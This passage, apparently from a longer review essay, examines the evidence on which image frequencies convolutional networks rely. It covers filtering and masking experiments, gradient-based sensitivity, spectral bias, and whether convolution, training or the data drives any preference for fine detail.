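| Cutoff $r$ | Accuracy on LFC | Accuracy on HFC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Removing all frequencies above 12 cycles lowered accuracy by 14 points, while removing all those up to 12 cycles lowered it by nearly 80. The network uses the finest detail in these small images but performs poorly on that detail alone. Removing the 49 lowest coefficients lowered accuracy by only 13 points, even though they hold about half the energy. The frequencies between 4 and 12 cycles seem to matter most, and the network does badly on both halves when a filter splits that range at 8.

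These figures vary between networks. Another ordinary network in the same paper scored 43.2 percent on the high-frequency component at $r=10$, 27.2 at $r=12$, 14.3 at $r=14$ and 10.5 at $r=16$. A ResNet-18 scored 23.6 percent at $r=12$. In all of them, the high-frequency component was nearly useless by $r=16$.

Lin and colleagues also looked inside the network, at the features in the layer just before the final scores. For each feature $k$ and each class $c$, they estimated a smooth curve $S_c^k$ that describes how often the feature takes each value $x$. If two classes have nearly the same curve, the feature can't tell them apart. Their measure compares the area the two curves share with the area they cover together, and can be written as

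$$1-\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j,\;k}\ \frac{\sum_x \min\big(S_{i}^k(x),S_{j}^k(x)\big)}{\sum_x \max\big(S_{i}^k(x),S_{j}^k(x)\big)}.$$

The measure of class separation is 0 when all classes look alike and 1 when they never overlap. For low-frequency components it rose from 0.19 at $r=4$ to 0.57 at $r=16$, and for high-frequency components it fell quickly as the cutoff rose. The researchers made a similar comparison with an older, hand-designed description of images based on the directions of local edges. This description separated the classes noticeably in every band, while the CNN's features barely separated them in the highest band. The researchers concluded that CNNs exploit high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, though people often cite this literature for nearly the opposite claim. However, the CNN had never trained on images without low frequencies. Its features may have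 failed to separate the classes because the whole input was unfamiliar and faint, in which case the measure understates how much the same detail contributes in a normal photograph.

### Small and large photographs

Most of the evidence for heavy dependence on fine detail comes from 32-pixel images. Krishnamachari and colleagues ran the same low-pass test on CIFAR-10 and on 25 ImageNet classes at 224 pixels:

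| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Test images | ImageNet, 25 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 94.9% | Whole | 84.6% |
| $r=11$ | 78.1% | $r=37$ | 77.2% |
| $r=7$ | 24.9% | $r=20$ | 54.2% |
| $r=5$ | 18.6% | | |

Cutoffs of 5 in the small images and 37 in the large ones both keep about the lowest third of each frequency axis. The first reduced accuracy by 76 points and the second by 7. A classifier of large photographs can therefore still be right most of the time when the images have lost more than nine tenths of their Fourier coefficients. Lin and colleagues found the same tolerance in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. It scored 91.7 percent at $r=128$, 89.5 at $r=64$ and 78.8 at $r=32$.

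Abello, working with Roberto Hirata and Zhangyang Wang, designed a test to compare datasets more evenly. They divided the spectrum into concentric rings that each held the same share of a dataset's energy, excluding average brightness. They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN, which both have 32-pixel images. They used ten rings for VGGFace2, a large collection of faces, and for a set of nine broad animal classes from ImageNet, both at 160 pixels. They trained networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families on unfiltered images, then deleted one ring at a time from the test images and recorded the loss of accuracy.

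On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of the five rings mattered most, and on SVHN the second and third. On the larger ImageNet pictures, the lower rings mattered most. Face images usually followed the ImageNet pattern, though for some networks the second ring mattered slightly more than the first. The network family affected the size of the losses but hardly changed which rings caused them, and depth had little effect.

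The highest-frequency ring was not the most important in any of the four datasets. The researchers found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggested that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for whatever bias there is. They also thought such a bias was unlikely to explain all of CNNs' brittleness or all of their ability to generalize.

### Problems with removing a band

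Accuracy may fall on filtered images because information is missing, because what remains looks unfamiliar, or both. Training on filtered images partly separates these causes, because the network then fails only when the information is gone. The network trained this way scored 78 percent at $r=5$, so missing information does not explain most of the ordinary network's fall to 19 percent. The ordinary network's decision rule still depended on the higher frequencies, although a different rule could have worked without them.

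The same network can appear biased towards high or low frequencies depending on which cutoff is reported. In Lin and colleagues' results for one ResNet-50, the network scores 41 percent on the high-frequency component and 32 percent on the low-frequency one at $r=8$, but 16 percent and 82 percent at $r=12$. Reporting results for a range of cutoffs avoids this problem, as does deleting narrow bands one at a time.

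Removing a single narrow frequency band can make it look unimportant, because neighbouring frequencies carry overlapping information. The network can still detect an edge from the remaining bands, even if it would fail after losing two or three bands together.

Rings of equal energy give researchers a rule for drawing the boundaries, but they don't necessarily hold equal information about the class. Abello et al. acknowledge this and suggest training a network on each ring alone to estimate how much useful information it holds. They define energy as the magnitude of a Fourier coefficient, whereas in Parseval's theorem it is the magnitude squared. In an image with amplitudes proportional to $1/f$, rings with equal total magnitude have roughly the same width, but the outer rings have a much smaller total squared magnitude than the inner ones.

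The researchers also divided the loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in pixel values, and the middle and higher rings had the highest ratios on every dataset. By Parseval's theorem, the mean squared change from deleting a ring is proportional to the squared energy in it. For an ideal 32-pixel image, the first of five rings would hold about half the squared energy and the last about 6 percent. If deleting either one reduced accuracy by the same amount, the ratio would be roughly eight times higher for the last. On the two datasets of larger pictures, the researchers themselves attribute the high ratios to the mean squared change shrinking much faster than the loss of accuracy.

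The ratio is a useful measure of how much damage an attacker could do per unit of change to the image, but it is a poor guide to how much the network depends on each band when nobody is attacking it.

### Measuring sensitivity without removing anything

Krishnamachari and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves the image whole. Training a network already involves calculating gradients, which tell how much the loss $L$ would change if a weight changed slightly. The same calculation works for each pixel of the input. With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform only re-expresses the pixels in new coordinates, as a rotation does, so transforming the pixel gradient gives the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients $\hat x$:

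$$\nabla_{\hat x}L=\mathcal F(\nabla_x L),\qquad P_k=\frac{\sum_{d(u,v)=k}|\mathcal F(\nabla_x L)(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{d(u,v)\ge 1}|\mathcal F(\nabla_x L)(u,v)|^2}.$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number, and $P_k$ is the share of the network's sensitivity at distance $k$. The researchers averaged $P_k$ over 1,000 images per dataset. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, and SVHN (house-number) networks to low ones. This order broadly agrees with the removal tests, including Jo and Bengio's finding that house-number classifiers tolerate severe blurring.

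The formula favours high frequencies because it adds up the power at each distance, and larger distances have more coefficients. A 32-pixel image has 12 coefficients at a distance of 2 but about 100 at a distance of 16. A network equally sensitive to every coefficient would therefore show a profile that rises steadily almost to the edge of the spectrum. This effect may partly explain the peak for CIFAR-10, but it does not explain the differences between datasets with images of the same size.

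Sensitivity to small changes is also different from dependence. The same paper uses, for another purpose, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty that pushed its sensitivity beyond about 11 cycles. If sensitivity measured dependence, removing those frequencies should have ruined this network, but at $r=11$ it scored 76.4 percent, about the same as the ordinary network's 78.1, and at $r=7$ it did better, with 34.5 percent to 24.9. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas deleting a band is a large change and can affect the network quite differently.

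A related method uses adversarial perturbations to infer which frequencies a network is sensitive to, because an attacker limited to small changes should concentrate them where the network reacts most. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied it to CNNs that classify ImageNet photographs in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. In every network, the power of the perturbations was low at the lowest frequencies and increased towards the high ones. But random noise with no preference for any frequency would also produce a rising profile, because the higher bands contain far more coefficients. In a 224-pixel image, the octave (a doubling of frequency) from 56 to 112 cycles contains about 59 percent of all coefficients, while only 37 coefficients lie below 3.5 cycles. The method is more reliable for comparing networks, which is how Shao and colleagues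 mainly use it.

### The band that people use

Critical-band masking is a standard way to find which frequencies matter when people perform a visual task. Vision scientists leave the image complete and add noise at selected frequencies. The more the observer needs those frequencies, the less noise it takes to spoil recognition. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used this test on 14 people and 76 neural networks.

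The researchers turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced the contrast to 20 percent and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide bands, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Observers chose among 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, with no time limit. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds. They call this curve the observer's channel, and its width at half height measures how broad a range of frequencies the observer needs. Natural photographs have about the same energy in every octave, so noise of a given strength is roughly as strong relative to the picture in each band, a balance that deleting everything beyond a cutoff does not provide.

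The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, and human recognition typically suffered most from noise between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Earlier work on letters and striped patterns had found similarly narrow channels. The networks' channels were all wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention instead of convolution, to 5.98 octaves for a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. Noise at frequencies both above and below the human channel impaired the networks' recognition but left people's almost unaffected.

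This supports premise 3 in a modified form. Networks and people rely on different frequencies, and the networks' range extends both below and above the human band. The human band itself covers fine detail. A 32-pixel image cannot contain a wave of 28 cycles along either axis, so the detail people depend on most in large photographs is finer than anything Wang and colleagues classed as imperceptible in CIFAR-10.

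That finding is in tension with the work of Wolff and colleagues, who made classifiers err more like people by blurring their images. The blur that worked best leaves about 15 percent of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and almost nothing at 56, so it removes most of the band that people seemed to need in the masking test. The viewing conditions probably explain part of the conflict. The people in Wolff and colleagues' data saw each picture only briefly, at a size where 28 cycles per image is about 9 cycles per degree, well above the usual peak of human sensitivity. The observers in the masking test could look as long as they liked, on their own screens at home. The method may also matter. Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking a band with noise and filtering it out give different results in people.

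For networks, masking has a similar weakness to filtering. A person who ignores a frequency band is presumably undisturbed by noise there, but a network might get little useful information from a band and still fail when noise appears in it, because no training image contained such noise. The grey, low-contrast pictures were also unusual inputs. Until the researchers adjusted the pixel values to match the average and spread of ordinary ImageNet images, only 20 of the 76 networks passed 50 percent accuracy even without noise. A wide channel is therefore good evidence that noise over a wide range of frequencies disturbs the network, but weaker evidence that the network uses that whole range to classify clean photographs.

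The width also varies among artificial networks. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, repeated the masking test on more than 1,200 models. Larger models tended to have narrower channels, as did models trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Extending the trend with size, they estimated that a model would need about 31 billion parameters to reach the human width. Some much smaller models had already reached it, and one matched the human curve almost exactly. Several models that combine convolution with attention also had narrow channels.

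Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel to the human width might make it more robust. Shao and colleagues tried a similar approach, replacing 30 or 50 percent of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, so that only that band still showed the object. Steering networks towards the human band of 28 to 56 cycles did not make them more robust to adversarial attacks, and sometimes made them less robust.

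### Measurements on recent models

CLIP is a widely used family of image classifiers that learn from captioned pictures instead of fixed lists of classes, with versions built on CNNs and on transformers. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) measured how sensitive three CLIP models are to each frequency band. They took two images from different classes and gradually blended one band of the first into the same band of the second, leaving the other frequencies unchanged so that the spectrum stayed complete. They then added up the changes in the model's score along the way and divided the total by the distance between the two images' components in that band.

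The low band covered the lowest quarter of the frequency range and the high band the top fifth. Sensitivity to the low band was 1.59 times sensitivity to the high band for a CLIP model based on ResNet-50, and 3.18 times for one based on a transformer. The ratio was only 0.57 for a model based on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, so the two convolutional networks were more sensitive to different bands. Dividing by distance raises the measured sensitivity to the high band, where images differ little in absolute terms, so the two ratios above 1 are more reliable. For those two models, replacing the whole low band would change the scores by even more, relative to replacing the whole high band, than the ratios indicate.

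The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues also tests how much a network relies on high frequencies. Their main model, a large CLIP-style transformer, correctly classified 78 percent of a set of distorted and stylised pictures. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes nearly everything above 32 cycles, lowered its accuracy to 75 percent. Their best Gaussian blur lowered it to 72 percent, the same as the human average. The model was using the fine detail, but removing it lowered accuracy by only three to six points.

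Vision-language models depend on both high and low frequencies when they answer questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) filtered images at a series of cutoffs and recorded when a model's answer changed. Removing either high or low frequencies changed answers, and the model's preference for its original answer weakened gradually well before the change. The paper also concludes that removing high frequencies does more harm, because answers flipped at smaller cutoffs under low-pass filtering. But a low-pass filter with a small cutoff removes nearly the whole image, while a high-pass filter with a small cutoff removes almost none of it. The two sets of cutoffs are therefore not directly comparable and do not establish which band matters more.

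In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave eight such models the simpler task of saying whether a faint pattern was visible in an image of filtered noise. They varied the contrast to measure each model's counterpart of the human contrast sensitivity function. The curves differed widely in shape, with correlations to the human curve between 0.31 and 0.86, and they shifted when the researchers reworded the question. Most of the models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. Detecting a pattern is a different task from classifying an object, but the curves helped predict how well the models performed on filtered images.

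The task also affects how much fine detail matters. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports filtering tests with a ResNet-18 on fine-grained classification, which involves telling similar-looking categories apart. As low-pass filters grew stronger, they began to remove detail that the classifier needed, while high-pass filters with the same kernel sizes caused a much more gradual decline in performance. The comparison is rough because matching kernel sizes does not equalise how much the two filters remove. Still, it fits Abello and colleagues' explanation for why their results differed between ImageNet animals and faces, which is that the features that distinguish one face from another are finer than those that distinguish a dog from a bird.

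## Whether the preference comes from convolution, training or data

Premise 4 is that something in CNNs, or in the way people train them, favours high frequencies. The cause could be the convolutions themselves, or the training procedure if the network learns some frequencies before others. Or a network may have no preference of its own and only reflect the photographs and labels it is trained on. Abello's results seem to favour the data explanation, since the frequencies that mattered hardly changed with the network family but changed a lot with the dataset. Other researchers altered the networks more radically and found a clear effect of architecture.

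### Sparse spectra and narrow filters

The case for convolution starts with networks that have no nonlinear step. Such a network, whatever its depth, computes a single weighted sum of the pixel values, $\langle x,\beta\rangle$, and the sign of the sum gives the predicted class in a two-class problem. The weights $\beta$ form an array the size of the image, and the coefficients of their Fourier transform $\hat\beta$ give the network's response to each image frequency. Images have so many pixels that many different $\beta$ can classify every training example correctly. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out which $\beta$ gradient descent, the usual training procedure, selects.

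In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer below. Training such a network leads to the $\beta$ with the smallest ordinary length $\|\beta\|_2$ among those with $y_n\langle x_n,\beta\rangle\ge 1$ for every training image $x_n$ and its label $y_n=\pm1$. Now take a network of $L$ layers in which all but the last are convolutions with filters as wide as the image. Training leads this network towards a solution (strictly, a stationary point) of

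$$\min_\beta\ \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\langle x_n,\beta\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n,\qquad \|\hat\beta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Both kinds of network can represent every possible $\beta$, so the difference comes entirely from how training proceeds in each.

The exponent $2/L$ arises because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. Each layer $l$ contributes a factor $\hat w_{l,k}$ at frequency $k$, and $\hat\beta_k$ is the product of the $L$ factors. Suppose that training also penalises the sum of the squared weights, a common practice called weight decay. The cheapest way to reach a given product is to make all the factors equal in size, so

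$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}|\hat w_{l,k}|^2\ \ge\ L\,|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}.$$

*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this equivalence for networks with many channels and outputs. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent behaves similarly even without weight decay.

The penalty favours predictors that use few frequencies. For example, a predictor with one coefficient of size 1 has the same Euclidean length as one with four coefficients of size ½, so a fully connected network favours neither. In a two-layer convolutional network, the penalty is twice as large for the second predictor as for the first, and in a four-layer one it is eight times as large. But moving the coefficients of $\hat\beta$ to other frequencies leaves the penalty unchanged, so it does not favour either high or low frequencies.

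Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the direction comes from real filters being narrow. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. In a row of 32 pixels, for example, a filter three pixels wide can completely block at most two of the 32 Fourier coefficients. A narrow filter therefore lets some fine detail through even if the detail is useless. From this they derive a theorem that narrowing the filters of a linear network moves the energy of $\hat\beta$ towards high frequencies.

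The uncertainty principle implies that a narrow filter responds to a wide range of frequencies, but not that it favors high or low ones. A narrow filter tuned to fine detail must therefore let some coarse layout through. The three-pixel filter (1, 2, 1)/4 blurs an image and doesn't respond to the finest stripes, while (−1, 2, −1)/4 responds most strongly to them.

The preprint's proof also has a gap in the step from one filter to a whole network. It assumes that the share of energy a stack of layers keeps at low frequencies can't exceed the product of the individual layers' shares. The blurring filter is a counterexample. It has about 92 percent of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range, so under this assumption two such layers could have at most 85 percent there, but applying the filter twice gives 98 percent. The case for a bias towards high frequencies therefore depends on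 the experiments.

### Experiments that change the architecture

Caro and colleagues compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width filters, convolutional networks with narrow filters, and locally connected networks. Locally connected networks also have narrow filters but learn separate weights for every position in the image, whereas a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. The networks had one or three hidden layers, some with nonlinear steps and some without. For the nonlinear networks, the researchers used the gradient of the output with respect to the image in place of $\beta$.

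The journal version, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels*, reports the frequency below which half the energy of $\hat\beta$ lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN, this frequency was higher for narrow convolutions than for full-width convolutions or locally connected layers. Narrow filters were therefore not enough without weights shared across positions. The researchers also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The share of energy at high frequencies fell as the filters widened, and this effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

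An experiment in the preprint tested whether this bias affects what a network can learn. Each CIFAR-10 class had its own faint random pattern, confined to a low, middle or high frequency band, which was added to every training and test image of that class. The preprint reports accuracies between 35 and 41 percent for linear networks without this artificial cue.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low-band cue | Middle-band cue | High-band cue |
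|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Narrow convolution | 1 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Narrow convolution | 3 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

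The columns are not comparable with each other, because the researchers made the low-band cue a thousand times stronger than the high-band one to allow for the greater natural energy at low frequencies. Results within a column are comparable, and they differ greatly. All eight networks compute only weighted sums of pixels and had the same images and labels, yet only the deep narrow convolution learned to use nearly all of the faint high-band cue. It did almost as well with the middle band, so its advantage was in picking up faint cues above the lowest frequencies, not just at the highest. One possible reason is that changing just a few weights in a shared filter can amplify fine stripes over the whole image.

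Narrow convolutions have a real advantage with faint cues, but the sparsity penalty doesn't seem to explain it. In another test, Caro and colleagues scattered the class cue over a random 20 or 10 percent of all Fourier coefficients. With the cue in fewer frequencies, the accuracy of full-width convolutions rose from 70 to 80 percent and that of fully connected networks fell from 53 to 45 percent, as the penalty predicts. Narrow convolutions beat both, with 97 and 92 percent. But in linear networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the narrow convolutions had the least sparse spectra $\hat\beta$ of the three. The ratio $\|\hat\beta\|_1/\|\hat\beta\|_2$, which is lower for sparser spectra, was 5.2 for narrow convolutions with one hidden layer, 4.1 for fully connected networks and 2.9 for full-width convolutions.

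For larger networks, the evidence comes mostly from the perturbations that fool them. On ImageNet, the perturbations for pure CNNs contained more high-frequency energy than those for vision transformers, and models that combine convolution with attention fell in between. These models were already trained, and their training may also have differed. A better-controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 showed the same difference between transformers and a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at about the same accuracy, 80 percent. A transformer's first layer cuts the image into patches and applies the same weights to each, which makes it a kind of convolution. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the perturbations' frequencies further. The attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7 percent of images for every architecture.

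Liang, Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*, varied only the filter width in the first layer of a ResNet-34, from 3 to 11 pixels, and trained three networks at each width to classify faces as male or female. Changing the width altered the frequency content of the perturbations that fooled the network, by amounts that differed across racial and gender groups. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so networks with similar accuracy can still respond to different frequencies.

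Abello's finding is compatible with all this. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet differ in many ways, but all are deep CNNs built mainly from filters three pixels wide. Swapping one for another barely changes the two properties that Caro and colleagues found important, narrow filters and shared weights. If the architecture biases all three families towards finer detail about equally, comparing them will show only the influence of the dataset.

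### Spectral bias

Training could also create a preference through spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, from 200 points on a line. The network learned the lower frequencies before the higher ones, even when the higher ones had up to ten times the amplitude. The researchers then shifted all the trained network's weights slightly in random directions. This degraded the higher frequencies much more than the lower ones, so the network needs more finely tuned weights to represent them.

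The next experiment used two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and added a wave $\beta\sin(k\|x\|)$ to each training label. Here $\|x\|$ is the length of the image treated as a vector of 784 pixel values, $\beta$ is the strength of the wave, and $k$ is its frequency. A low-frequency wave badly hurt the network's performance on new digits, but a high-frequency wave did little harm to the best performance reached during training, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it began to fit the wave. Frequency in this experiment means how quickly the label changes as the whole image gets brighter or darker, not the presence of fine stripes in the digit.

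Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the method to modern CNNs and all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used a wave to set how much of each label's probability moved from the correct class to the others, rather than adding the wave to a single number. Networks fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but had not fitted the fastest after 250 passes through the training data.

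Their other method, which needs no altered labels, was to blend one test image gradually into another and measure how quickly the network's output changed. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the output varied more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. A trained classifier needs sharp changes at the boundaries between classes, so spectral bias doesn't mean that its output varies slowly everywhere.

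Neither result establishes which image frequencies a network will use, because a slowly varying function can depend entirely on the finest stripes in an image. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the connection directly by using labels that rose and fell in a wave, at a fixed rate, as one striped pattern in the image grew stronger. The network fitted the wave most readily when the stripes had a low, but not zero, image frequency.

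Several possible causes of the preference have been suggested, without a conclusion about which is right. Training images may sample the low-frequency directions more densely, the high-frequency parts of photographs may be too faint, or the convolutional architecture may be responsible. Faintness would matter because photographs differ so little in their amount of any one fine stripe pattern that a label depending on it barely varies from image to image, which leaves little for the network to learn.

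Faintness also slows learning in a simpler way. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, with uncorrelated frequencies, the weight on each frequency approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the average power at that frequency. In images whose power falls as $1/f^2$, a weight at 12 cycles would converge 144 times more slowly than a weight at one cycle. Such a model learns an image's coarse layout first because photographs have more power at low frequencies, even though nothing in the model favours them. Raising the contrast of the fine detail would remove the delay.

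### The order in which CNNs learn image frequencies

Wang and colleagues looked for this order in CNNs by training one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with randomly shuffled ones. Shuffling makes the labels unpredictable from the images, so the second network could only memorise them. It needed 300 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach about the accuracy the first network reached in 100. During training, the researchers tested both networks on low-frequency versions of the training images. The network with correct labels classified around 40 percent of the images at $r=4$ correctly after one epoch, while the other barely learned to classify any of them.

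The two networks had the same architecture and images, and only the pairing of images with labels differed, so neither convolution nor the spectrum of photographs can fully determine what a network learns. Wang and colleagues concluded that the first network preferred low frequencies because learning them reduced error fastest, while the second treated low and high frequencies equally. The conclusion about the second network is less secure, because a filter with $r=4$ removes nearly half the energy of a typical image. A network that has memorised individual pictures may fail on any version changed that much, whichever frequencies it relied on.

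After every training epoch, Lin and colleagues used gradients to calculate how sensitive a ResNet-50's error was to each frequency in the CIFAR-10 test images. Sensitivity peaked at low frequencies at first, then at middle ones. The peak reached high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs, so most of the improvement came before the peak settled at high frequencies. A ResNet-18 showed the same shift, as did networks trained on larger ImageNet photographs.

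They call this sequence "learning priority", but a gradient with respect to the image measures what the error is currently sensitive to, which is not necessarily what the network is learning. A network might have learned the low frequencies so well that small changes in them no longer affect its answers. Caro and colleagues also found that the perturbations that fool a ResNet-18 become smaller and move from low to high frequencies during training. This agrees with the gradient spectra, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the attack computes its perturbations from the same kind of gradient.

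Lin and colleagues also calculated gradient spectra for the network they trained on mixed images, in which the low frequencies came from a picture of the wrong class. Early in training, this network still responded to low frequencies, although they were useless for predicting the label, but it shifted to high frequencies much sooner than an ordinary network. The frequencies a network responds to therefore seem to depend at first on where the energy in the images lies, and later on which frequencies carry information about the label.

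The details of the training recipe matter as well. Wang and colleagues varied one setting at a time and tracked accuracy on filtered images:

- Larger batches, meaning more images per training step, made networks less sensitive to high frequencies and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Smaller batches gave higher accuracy overall.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a common range, increased the use of both low and high frequencies.
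- Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, left accuracy about the same but made networks use much more of the high frequencies.
- Plain stochastic gradient descent led to much heavier use of high frequencies than four other optimisers, including Adam.

Wang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation works partly by amplifying faint cues to the size of strong ones. To test this, they trained networks on images containing only low frequencies. Batch normalisation sped up training less as the cutoff radius shrank, and least at $r=4$, where little faint detail was left to amplify. This fits the idea that high frequencies are slow to learn because they are faint.

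The result for Mixup is less certain, because Lin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Mixup lowered accuracy on the high-frequency component at $r=12$ from 15.9 to 13.4 percent and raised accuracy on the low-frequency component from 81.5 to 85.4 percent. They concluded that Mixup mainly increases the use of middle frequencies. CutMix, a related method that combines two images, raised accuracy on both components. The two groups used different networks and optimisers, so Mixup's effect on frequency use may depend on the rest of the training setup.

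### Changing the data

If training merely follows the data, it should be possible to make a network learn high frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tried this with artificial images (the first author is Shunxin Wang, not the Haohan Wang of the original argument). They divided the spectrum of a 32-pixel image into four bands of equal width, from the lowest, $B_1$, to the highest, $B_4$. They then built four datasets with four classes each, generating every image by adding together at least eight randomly chosen frequencies from the bands allowed for its class. Within those bands, lower frequencies were more likely, as in natural photographs. Each dataset has one special band $b$:

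| Class | Allowed bands | If $b=B_4$ | Extra pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_0$ | All except $b$ | $B_1,B_2,B_3$ | Yes |
| $C_1$ | All except $b$ | $B_1,B_2,B_3$ | No |
| $C_2$ | All | $B_1,B_2,B_3,B_4$ | No |
| $C_3$ | Only $b$ | $B_4$ | No |

The extra pattern consists of eight diagonal waves, which the researchers removed from the other classes. Without it, nothing would separate $C_0$ from $C_1$.

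During the first 500 training steps, a ResNet-18 trained on each of the four datasets learned to recognise class $C_3$ first and $C_0$ next. This held even when $C_3$ contained only the highest frequencies. A CNN therefore starts with whatever most easily separates the classes, which is not always the low image frequencies.

The design makes the task easier than it would be in photographs, though. An image of class $C_3$ contains nothing outside its band, so the high frequencies hold all of its energy and are not faint. When $b=B_4$, $C_3$ is also the only class without coarse layout, so the network could recognise it by the absence of low frequencies, without learning anything specific about the high ones. The experiment therefore rules out a strict low-to-high order of learning, but it doesn't show that a faint, informative detail can be learned before a strong low-frequency cue.

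Lin and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by adding high-frequency energy to real CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained small filters to create a peak at the high end of the spectrum, applied them to the photographs, and then restored the original low frequencies. They used the same filters for every image in one dataset and a different set for each class in the other, so that the added detail in the second also indicated the class. They aimed for the same average spectrum in both datasets and tested each network on images filtered the same way as its training images. Accuracy on the high-frequency component was as follows.

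| Training and test images | $r=12$ | $r=14$ | $r=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Same filters for all classes | 15.5% | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Different filters for each class | 68.2% | 42.4% | 30.4% |

Adding energy unrelated to the class made the high frequencies less useful, and accuracy fell to 15.5 percent, though some of that decline may have come from the added energy obscuring natural cues. Adding class-specific energy more than doubled accuracy at $r=12$, to 68 percent. The filters had put the class cue into the test images too, so this increase does not mean that the network had become better at recognising natural detail. The comparison still shows that the same architecture, trained the same way, can make heavy or light use of high frequencies depending on how well they predict the label.

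Over the first three epochs, both networks' gradient spectra followed the spectra of their training images, whether or not the added detail was informative. Lin and colleagues concluded that a frequency's energy mainly affects how early a network learns it, while its link with the class mainly affects how well the network can eventually use it.

### Combining the explanations

A linear model with a single layer shows how these influences can act together. Suppose it minimises squared error plus a weight-decay penalty of strength $\lambda$, and that the frequencies in the images are uncorrelated. The solution is then

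$$\hat\beta_k=b_k\,\frac{s_k}{s_k+\lambda},$$

where $s_k$ is the average power at frequency $k$ and $b_k$ is the weight that would be best without a penalty. If a frequency is unrelated to the label, $b_k$ is zero and the model ignores it, however strong it is. If it is informative but faint, the penalty shrinks its weight. In images with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, setting $\lambda$ to one hundredth of the power at one cycle leaves 99 percent of the ideal weight at one cycle and 41 percent at 12 cycles.

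Godfrey and colleagues extend this reasoning to deep convolutional networks through the penalty with exponent $2/L$. They predict that a CNN's sensitivity will follow the spectrum of its training images, more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay. They report that nonlinear CNNs matched this prediction on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and they also trained CNNs on a high-pass version of CIFAR-10. For ordinary photographs, they predict a bias towards low frequencies, whereas Caro and colleagues had arrived at a bias towards high frequencies from much the same mathematics.

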